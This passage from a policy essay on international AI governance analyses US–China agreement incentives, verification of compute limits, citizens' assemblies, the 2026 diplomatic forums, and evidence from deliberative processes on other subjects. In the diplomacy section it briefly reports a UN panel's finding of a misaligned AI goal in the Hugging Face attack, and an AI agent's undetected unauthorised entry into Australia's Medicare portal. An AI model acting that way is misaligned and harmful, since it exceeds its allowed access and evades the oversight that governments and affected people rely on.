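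This simple version assumes that the states choose once, value outcomes equally and care only about averages. It also assumes that B finds out early enough to catch up, that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that A expects B to keep the agreement. Relaxing some of these assumptions would considerably change the required chance of detection.

| Assumption | Chance of detection must exceed |
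|---|---|
| As above, with no penalty at home | 33% |
| The cheater also loses 1 at home if caught | 25% |
| False alarms end one honest agreement in ten | 40% |
| A thinks B is as likely to cheat as not | 50% |
| Racing alone is worth 10 instead of 4 | 78% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military superiority will accept a high risk of getting caught breaking the agreement. Fear of a race can also weaken an agreement. If B thinks a race is worse than falling behind, it won't start racing when it catches A cheating, and A keeps its 4. B then needs another penalty, such as cutting off A's chip supply.

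States therefore need verification to raise p, and a domestic commitment that penalizes cheating. They also need to agree on what is fair, since real states don't start as equals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. AI negotiators would face the same difficulty. Freezing each country's computing power at its present level would preserve the American lead, while setting an equal limit for both would remove it.

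### What rivals can check

An inspector has to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners claim, and that there are no secret ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones and preventing their misuse.

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a few factories. But tracking may become harder. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees few Chinese orders for the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, because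 China is building its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind. American export controls give Washington leverage now, but they also encourage China to build factories that foreign inspectors could not enter without its consent.

Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch searched only for large data centres, and located just 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would still have no known owner after further tracing.

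The table shows what they say is visible from outside each site and how long the site would need for two sizes of training run. The times are based on an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second. Illinois's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶ operations. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training above 10²⁴ operations.

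| Chips at a site | What outsiders could see | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 3 days | Almost 10 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost 10 months | 79 years |

Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. One program that searches satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Inspectors could therefore enforce a training limit of 10²⁶ operations much more easily than one of 10²⁴, which a site with 1,000 chips could exceed in a month. The draft treaty would go further by monitoring any group of more than 16 top chips, which satellites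 can't detect at that size.

These limits will get harder to enforce as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. A state can also hide a site, for example underground. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may be able to find more sites than public researchers can.

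Checking what a known data centre is doing raises different problems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods, any of which could in principle verify compliance alone. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, combined with rerunning part of the declared work to see whether it matches

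The other three rely on people, namely whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could use these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their report is a working paper and has not been formally peer reviewed. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They think states could probably verify many agreements even very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries.

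Both assessments can be right, because some rules are much easier to check than others. An inspector who sees that chips have no power knows they aren't training anything, but telling forbidden training from permitted training requires tools that don't fully exist. For now, states could verify a halt at known sites more reliably than a rule about which models they may train there.

Verifying that countries follow a technical rule may not make anyone safer. For example, a model could stay below a limit on computing power and still be good at attacking hospitals. Inspectors could also steal a model's design or learn military secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using devices that both sides have examined and requiring several parties to approve any step that would shut down chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement,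 which may be the hardest part of an agreement between them.

### Would voters punish a government that cheats?

Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes could reduce the dangers of a race. These processes may show where people in different countries agree, expose a gap between what the public wants and what its leaders do, and help a government signal that it means no harm. Ovadya and colleagues don't test these possibilities.

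A government's signal is convincing only if sending it has a downside. A rival learns little if a government asks an assembly what to offer in negotiations but remains free to ignore the answer. The rival would learn more if the government had promised to publish the answer and send it to the legislature for a vote, because a government that planned to cheat would prefer to avoid that scrutiny.

There is some evidence that deliberation helps people in different countries find common ground. In Stanford's 2025 forum, participants in both India and the United States wanted AI agents to ask users about their culture instead of guessing. But the two countries are not rivals in AI, and it is easier to agree on how a consumer product should behave than on how many AI chips each army may have.

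The political scientist James Fearon proposed in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down face penalties at home, which he called "audience costs." He suggested that these penalties are higher in democracies, so other states should find democratic leaders' threats more believable. They correspond to the penalty of 1 in the game, but for abandoning a threat instead of breaking a promise.

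Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face such costs too. In a one-party state, senior officials may be able to remove a leader who embarrasses the country, while a dictator who controls the security services and all appointments has less to fear. She found that democracies' threats worked better than those of a few types of regime, such as personal dictatorships, but no better than those of most others.

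In 2012, Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that the databases earlier researchers had used included many disputes in which nobody had made a clear threat. When the two looked only at explicit demands backed by military threats, democracies were no more successful than other states.

Voters may react differently to broken promises than to abandoned threats. In a survey experiment published in 2014, Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a leader who broke a trade agreement. People who already had strong opinions on trade cared mostly about whether they liked the policy, while those without strong opinions were more likely to object to the broken promise. If the same pattern held for an AI agreement, voters who want their country to win the AI race might reward a government for cheating, and those who fear AI might punish it. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012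 that presidents who backed down from threats could escape blame by citing new information. A government that broke an AI agreement may be able to do the same, since new information about AI arrives every month.

The penalty at home is therefore too uncertain for an agreement to depend on it. Negotiators should aim for a chance of detection high enough to deter cheating even without it.

Democracy may contribute more by making secrets harder to keep. A journalist or whistleblower in a free country can expose a hidden data centre, which raises p, the chance that cheating is detected. But this helps only the democracy's rival. If China has a 50% chance of detecting American cheating and the United States has a 20% chance of detecting Chinese cheating, then cheating would bring the United States 2.5 on average, less than the 3 from pacing, but it would bring China 3.4. The United States would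 have good reason not to sign until China accepted enough inspections to close the gap in detection.

### Changes of government, and states without free elections

A new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's promises. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. It has also left the Paris climate agreement twice and rejoined it once. Presidents joined both agreements without a Senate vote, which made it easier for later presidents to leave.

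A Senate-approved treaty is somewhat harder to abandon, but the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, 30 years after ratifying it, by giving six months' notice. Notice gives the other side time to respond. An AI agreement should require inspections to continue during the notice period, so a state can't use those months to race in secret.

Relations between the United States and China currently depend heavily on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In November 2026, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump has two years left in office. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which limits what he can deliver. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect political change in Washington to test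 the fragile détente.

China has no election in which voters could punish the government for breaking an agreement. Weeks's argument suggests that senior party members might punish Xi instead. But China abolished its two-term limit for presidents in 2018, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone in the party could still remove him. Foreign governments should assume that he would face almost no penalty at home.

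States without free elections can still hold deliberations. In 2005, the Chinese township of Zeguo held a deliberative poll in which randomly chosen residents ranked 30 building projects, and officials funded the top 12. The residents had real influence over a local budget, but the Communist Party decided what they could discuss, and it would be much less likely to let them criticise its military programmes. If the Chinese government held an assembly on AI, other governments should treat the result as evidence of what Chinese citizens could safely say.

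### Assembling a public from many countries

Nobody has a list of the world's residents to draw names from, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate picked random points on a map, with crowded areas more likely to be chosen. Local organisations recruited people near each point, and a second lottery chose 100 of them as members. The members met online for 68 hours and presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but negotiators had no duty to respond.

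The Global Citizens' Assembly on climate and food used a similar method. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026), its organisers drew the locations in September 2025 and gave slightly more places to regions that climate change threatens most. The 105 members met online for 14 three-hour sessions from January to March 2026. The process took about six months from the first draw, twice as long as the release case allows.

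If organisers drew 105 people at random from the world's population for an assembly on AI, about 18 would come from India, 18 from China and four from the United States. The assembly would have a 74% chance of including nobody from Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and an 80% chance of including nobody from the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. This method is fair to individuals, but American negotiators could easily dismiss a result on which only four Americans had voted. A second requirement, such as majority support within each region, would make that harder, but would also let one region block a proposal.

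Having an interpreter repeat each remark after the speaker roughly halves the time for discussion, so the 42 hours of the food assembly would shrink to about 21. Simultaneous interpretation avoids this but costs more and needs a good internet connection. Terms such as "safeguard" may also have no exact equivalent, so two language groups could vote for the same sentence with different rules in mind. Translating the final text back into the original language before the vote would expose some of these differences.

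The food assembly's working groups were made up of people in similar time zones. This is practical, but in an assembly on AI it would keep American and Chinese members apart, because Washington is 12 or 13 hours behind Beijing. At least some sessions should mix them, even if some members have to get up early.

Members would also start with very different knowledge. About 2.2 billion people are offline, according to UN figures in Stokel-Walker (2026), *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. A representative group of 105 would include about 28 people who don't use the internet. Lending them laptops and teaching them the basics would let them join the meeting, but they would still have less experience with AI than members who use chatbots at work every day. Organisers could give them extra sessions beforehand and let them call experts from their own regions. Otherwise the most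 experienced members may define the question for everyone else.

The European Union can avoid many of these problems because it has common institutions and professional interpreters. In November 2026, the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience finished three months of work on subjects that included AI, social media and technological independence. The Brussels Times reports that about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions and made 23 recommendations. Other people contributed ideas through more than 500 local events and an online platform.

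The panel's members gave their recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. A month earlier, she had told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, said the recommendations would "inform" its work. This is L1 on the scale of democracy levels. A good test of any citizens' panel on AI would be whether it could change a position like Virkkunen's.

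### A global assembly or local ones?

In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) argue for a global assembly because a few companies and states make decisions that affect everyone. They think national rules mostly respond to harm after it happens, and that governments competing for dominance leave the public out. They expected the Global Citizens' Assembly to start discussing AI in early 2026, but its sessions from January to March were about food. Wilson has a stake in the idea, as he is also an author of a report that proposes permanent links between such assemblies and the UN.

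A different approach, which Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane named "AI Localism" in 2020, starts with cities and regions. Its main advantage is that local governments already have the power to act. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition, and in 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki published registers of the algorithms they use. Residents can see how a camera or data centre affects their own street, and they know which politicians are responsible. Cities can also try out rules, drop the ones that fail, and copy ones that have worked elsewhere.

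Local rules can still be weak. New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain hiring algorithms, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. Some employers may have been exempt, and the law let employers judge for themselves whether it applied to them. A city also has no control over a model that a foreign company trains abroad. If it bans a data centre, the company planning it can build in the next county.

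Local assemblies can work well for decisions about how AI is used, but questions that no single country can settle are better suited to a global assembly. In the release case, a global assembly could discuss how long companies should wait so that hospitals in poorer countries, which a national assembly might overlook, can repair their systems. But the global assembly would need a government or international body to receive its answer, and so far no such body can enforce it.

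A more practical step would be for several democracies to hold citizens' assemblies at the same time, with the same question and briefing. Each government would get an answer from its own citizens, and negotiators could start with the points on which all the assemblies agreed. China could read the results even if it did not take part.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

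The UN scientific panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September, the panel assessed the attack on Hugging Face. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all occurred together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel has no power to inspect anyone, and its main contribution could be to give rival governments the same account of the danger. If that account leads a state to see less value in racing alone, the state will need less policing. Xinhua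 is China's state news agency, so readers in China and the West could at least hear the same warning.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and is scheduled to meet again in May 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the Dialogue meets for two days a year, does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. More than 1,500 written submissions arrived before the first meeting. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments put building their own countries' AI capacity first. More than 150 countries have none of the large data centres used for AI, so their governments may see an agreement to slow AI development as a way of keeping them behind. A fair deal would probably have to include access to AI as well as limits on it.

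*The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) reports that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make commitments to the wider group. Stokel-Walker reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". The same week, the UN launched a separate commission on AI with heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but no civil society groups.

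Campaigners launched the Citizens' Track in Geneva on 7 July to connect public deliberations with these talks. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, lists 12 organisers, including the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks governments for "docking points", which are fixed places in official meetings where someone has to consider assemblies' conclusions. This is sensible because officials can easily ignore a report they don't have to read, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. A day after the launch, 180 people from governments, companies and civil society met in Geneva. According to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026), a common conclusion of their discussions was that international forums still do not show how public input changes the outcome.

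Direct talks between Washington and Beijing began more recently. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The quoted passages do not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

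Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. The promise is welcome but unusually hard to verify, because satellite images can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough. In the same week, Washington tightened its restrictions on chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

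People in the industry have asked for coordination too. AI staff called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and agreed that pacing was needed, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

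The game predicts this behaviour, because a company can accept evaluators without losing its lead but would lose it by slowing down alone. Competitors who agree to delay their products may also break competition law, so a government would probably have to authorise the agreement. Even then, American companies could still fear Chinese ones. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body to set standards for containing dangerous models and keep a register of serious incidents, because they thought voluntary promises were not enough.

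| Forum | Who takes part | Who is missing | What it can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Anyone with power to inspect | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies and civil society | Firm commitments from the United States and China | Nothing |
| Citizens' Track | Campaigners, researchers and local assemblies | Governments with a duty to respond | Nothing |
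| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Every other country, and both publics | Only what the two leaders choose to honour |

A channel for reporting AI incidents is the best place for the United States and China to begin, because it needs no inspectors inside either country's laboratories. They could agree to report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's computers within 72 hours of discovering it. The affected country could sometimes check its own logs for entries that had not been reported. Australia's systems failed to detect OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal, so the American and Chinese governments would have to improve their monitoring, which they have good reason to do even if the agreement fails.

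## Using the same capabilities for decisions about other subjects

Much of what the release assembly needs is not specific to AI. A government that had trained a reserve of citizens, set up a fair lottery and accepted a duty to answer recommendations could use all three to decide where to bury nuclear waste or whether to allow editing human embryos. Money spent on democratic capabilities for AI would therefore improve other decisions, while working on those decisions would give people practice for decisions about AI.

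### What carries over from AI, and what doesn't

AI is hard to govern partly because the people in charge have a personal stake in the outcome. Legislators also have a stake when they choose a voting system, because it sets the rules for their own re-election. A developer's mistakes can hurt people who never use its model, and a leak from a nuclear waste site can hurt neighbours who used little of the electricity. The waste also stays dangerous for thousands of years, long after the ministers responsible for it have left office. Decisions about embryo editing, like decisions about releasing a model, involve both technical disputes and disagreements about values. Scientists can estimate how often an edit goes wrong, but they can't use that estimate alone to decide whether parents should be free to take the risk.

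Some of the work in a deliberative process has to start again with each subject, so the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Why focus on deliberative processes?* is only partly right to call these processes "modular" infrastructure that works at many scales and in any jurisdiction.

| Task | What organisers can reuse | What a decision on nuclear waste would need |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting people | Address lists, lottery software, recruiters | A decision on whether people near the site get extra seats |
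| Informing them | Facilitators, voting rules, ways to check a briefing for balance | Geologists and engineers who disagree with one another |
| Getting an answer | Deadlines for replies, a public record of each recommendation | A promise from a different ministry or company |
| Checking compliance | Protection for whistleblowers, rules on auditors' independence | Radiation monitors and access to the site, instead of access to models and logs |
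| Acting quickly | The trained reserve | Usually nothing, because the decision can wait a year |

So far, people working on AI governance have borrowed more from work on other subjects than they have contributed to it. Chwalisz's 2020 OECD report, *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, covers 289 deliberative processes, including 43 on urban planning, 32 on health and 28 on infrastructure. These older cases are therefore the best evidence of what the capabilities can do.

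### Six cases

| Process | Participants | What most of them supported | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly, 2004 | 160 citizens and a chair | A new voting system (146 votes to 7) | 57.7% of voters approved it, but it needed 60% |
| Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Same-sex marriage (79%) | 62% of voters approved it in 2015 |
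| Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Abortion without restriction as to reasons (64%) | 66% of voters repealed the constitutional ban in 2018 |
| South Australia's second jury on nuclear waste, 2016 | About 350 citizens | Refusing to store other countries' waste (two thirds) | The government dropped the plan |
| Mongolia's deliberative poll, 2017 | 669 citizens | Ten proposals for changing the constitution | Parliament amended the constitution in 2019 |
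| France's convention on the end of life, 2022–23 | 184 citizens | Legal help to die (76%) | The lower house passed a bill in 2025 |

Ireland had a strong link between deliberation and decision. The government had promised to respond to each of the convention's recommendations within four months, and only a referendum can change the Irish constitution, so voters made the final decision on any amendment. But the convention's members did not control which recommendations reached voters, and the government held referendums on only a few.

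The Irish bodies probably had more effect on politicians than on voters, because they showed nervous party leaders that ordinary people could discuss marriage and abortion calmly and support change. Good deliberation doesn't explain why the marriage referendum passed. Polls had shown majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it. On the day of the referendum, 73% of voters rejected another change the convention had supported, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates. In 2024 voters also rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

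British Columbia's assembly helped give Canada its reputation as an early adopter of such methods, according to Mattes and Massie in *Failure to Launch*. The government promised a referendum in advance, and the members had most of a year to learn and deliberate. But the process lacked the capability to inform everyone else, and many voters knew little about the proposed voting system when they voted on it. The proposal won a majority in 77 of the province's 79 districts, and the immediate cause of its defeat was the rule requiring 60% of the vote. Better information might not have saved it, since support fell to 39% in a second referendum in 2009, even though the government had paid for campaigns on both sides.

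In Mongolia, a legal requirement automatically triggered a deliberative poll on amending the constitution. *What are the hard conversations happening around the world?*, a blog post by a facilitation firm, describes Mongolia as the first country to require deliberative polling by law. Participants discussed six possible amendments in the Government Palace over a weekend. Support for adding a second chamber to parliament fell from 61% to 30%, and the 2019 amendments did not create one. The poll may not explain that outcome, however, because parliament had no duty to follow it and its members had their own reason not to create a rival chamber.

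South Australia selected its jury poorly. In *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (Ryan, Parry and colleagues, 2022), Matt Ryan, a former adviser to a state premier, writes that people saw the jury as infiltrated by members of interest groups. The government could not correct this without appearing to tamper with the jury, so it was essentially forced to accept the jury's answer. The state had held juries since 2013 on subjects from cycling to alcohol-related violence, but as of May 2022 it had held none since this one. Ryan's former job may make him sympathetic to the government, and a better-selected jury might also have refused the waste. But the case shows that it is dangerous to try to fix a jury's selection after its members have met.

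South Korea's 2017 poll on two unfinished reactors went better. The president had wanted to stop building them but promised in advance to follow the result. Almost 60% of the 471 participants voted to finish the reactors, and construction resumed. His public promise was easier to keep because few people doubted how the organisers had chosen the participants.

The French convention had time and information, with 27 days of meetings, but its members, like those of the earlier climate convention, could not make parliament respond by a fixed date. The government took a year to introduce a bill, and President Macron ended debate on it in June 2024 by dissolving the National Assembly. The new Assembly passed a bill by 305 votes to 199 in May 2025, more than two years after the convention had reported, and the Senate still had to consider it.

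### Why successes are easier to find

These cases are not a fair sample, because researchers write far more about successes. *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation* reviewed ten years of articles in seven journals and found 151 empirical articles on deliberation. About 64% presented best practices. Only seven examined cases that their own authors considered failures or extremely problematic, and none of those seven articles appeared in the five leading political science journals. One of the paper's two researchers coded the articles himself, knowing what they were looking for, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the imbalance is large.

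Spada and Ryan trace part of it to money. Organisations that run assemblies need good evaluations to win their next contract, and they increasingly ask academics on their research boards to sign confidentiality agreements. Academics who criticise a process may also give its political opponents a reason to abolish it. Spada and Ryan cite British Columbia as an exceptional case that people mistake for typical. Their less flattering example is participatory budgeting in Brazil, where residents help decide how a city spends its money. A census of these programmes found that only about half survived for four years.

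### How often governments act on recommendations

According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 member countries held 716 deliberative processes between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 participants. Of the 148 held in 2021–2023, 70% were local or regional.

Much less is known about what happened afterwards. The OECD's 2020 figures on implementation cover only 55 cases. Authorities carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of these cases, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. If the 55 cases came from the 289 processes in the 2020 collection, authorities are known to have carried out every recommendation in about 22 of the 289. The true share could then be anywhere from 8%, if they did so in none of the other 234, to 89%, if they did so in all of them. Chwalisz admits that the data are too limited to say firmly that authorities usually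 implement most recommendations.

The sample is also biased towards successful processes. It includes only those where a public authority had agreed to respond to the recommendations or act on them, so it leaves out assemblies that campaigners organised and governments ignored. A Spanish study of 39 cases of citizen participation more generally found full implementation in only one case in ten and partial implementation in eight in ten.

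"Partial" covers both a city that carries out one of 20 proposals and a city that carries out 19. Many summaries also count acceptance, which is easier to find in official documents. The facilitation firm's blog post, for example, cites an OECD finding that authorities accepted at least half of the recommendations in about two thirds of cases, but a minister can accept a recommendation and never fund it.

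### Trust among people who did not take part

Advocates often present assemblies as a remedy for distrust of government. The OECD's *Governments should strengthen public trust by improving efficiency, citizen engagement and access* (2025) reports that 39% of people in member countries trust their national government, and that 37% think it balances the interests of present and future generations. But few people can serve in an assembly, so assemblies can raise trust across a country only if they also raise it among people who merely hear about them.

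*Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (Van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviewed 60 studies of small-scale deliberation's lasting effects on participants and its effects on everyone else. It found some consistent signs of both, but described the evidence for most effects as tentative because few studies had tested each one.

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) asked 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to read an invented newspaper article about how the government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, an assembly of 50 randomly chosen citizens had recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided alone. Readers then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how answers from readers of the assembly versions differed from those of readers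 told that the government decided alone.

| | Government adopted both measures | Government adopted neither |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

An assembly that the government ignored therefore left readers less satisfied than no assembly. When the government adopted one of two measures, support was also 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without an assembly. This is the most worrying result, because partial adoption is common in practice. Applying the effects on fairness to the OECD's 55 cases gives a small average gain of 0.03 to 0.12 points. With the Spanish shares, the average becomes a loss of 0.12 to 0.26 points.

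These averages are only illustrations, because the readers came from a volunteer panel that overrepresented men, older people and graduates, and they read one article about an invented assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere also treat the result on partial adoption as exploratory. A government that rejects a recommendation for a good, published reason may lose less trust than one that simply picks other measures.

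Still, the experiment gives the developer in the release case a reason not to call an assembly to improve its reputation if it would ignore a refusal. The experiment also gives governments a reason to ask narrow questions. An assembly that makes three recommendations the government can carry out will probably build more trust than one that makes 149, most of which parliament will change.

### Who should pay

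A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from people who haven't paid. Published lottery software is an example. Suppose a better program costs €2 million to develop and saves each assembly €50,000. At the 2021–2023 rate, OECD countries would hold about 49 assemblies a year and save almost €2.5 million, more than the program cost to develop. But no city that holds one assembly would spend €2 million to save €50,000, and each would prefer that another city paid.

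The Collective Intelligence Project makes this argument for democratic innovation in general, which it says society under-provides unless someone intervenes. A further problem for AI is that the richest potential funders are the companies that the process might restrain. The Project and other organisations that develop these methods depend on people accepting the argument. The argument also doesn't cover everything an assembly needs. For example, a facilitator can only work in one place at a time, so governments should pay for facilitators as they would for any other service.

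Permanent bodies may reduce costs because they reuse staff and procedures. The OECD's *Innovative public participation* counts 41 permanent or recurring arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. The OECD's *Taking action to achieve meaningful citizen participation* adds that regular participation improves the skills of both officials and citizens. This is plausible, but a permanent body can waste money every year if nobody listens to it.

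Critics could reply that democracies should first spend the money on elections, courts, local news and the civil service. This is a strong objection, because citizens' assemblies depend on all four, while elections and courts work without assemblies. The Irish and Canadian proposals went to referendums, so they needed an honest count. The release assembly needs a court to enforce its contract with the developer. British Columbia's voters needed someone to explain a complicated voting system, which is a job for local journalists. A recommendation that parliament adopts will still fail if no official has time to carry it out.

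People who fund and study this area seem to have similar priorities. Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, interviewed 40 of them for the Packard Foundation, an American charity. The interviewees wanted shared resources for the field and more experiments, but the priorities that recurred across subjects were capable institutions, independent measurement, and attention to who owns and controls AI. The interviewees included Aviv Ovadya and a representative of the Collective Intelligence Project, so the group was not hostile to assemblies.

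Assemblies are cheap by the standards of public spending, which makes the choice less stark. British Columbia's assembly cost about 5.5 million Canadian dollars, or roughly $1.30 per resident. That sum would not have rescued the province's courts or newspapers. But officials' time is often scarcer than money, and a ministry that has to answer 20 recommendations has less time for its other work.

A country with unreliable courts or elections should repair those first, since an assembly there could only give advice that the government is free to ignore. Elsewhere, a modest shared fund makes sense, and it should first pay for gathering information that nobody now has a reason to collect. Medical researchers register many trials before they know the results, which makes failures harder to hide. Governments could register assemblies in the same way, recording the question, the selection method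 and the promised reply, and pay an outside evaluator to report three years later on what the authority did.
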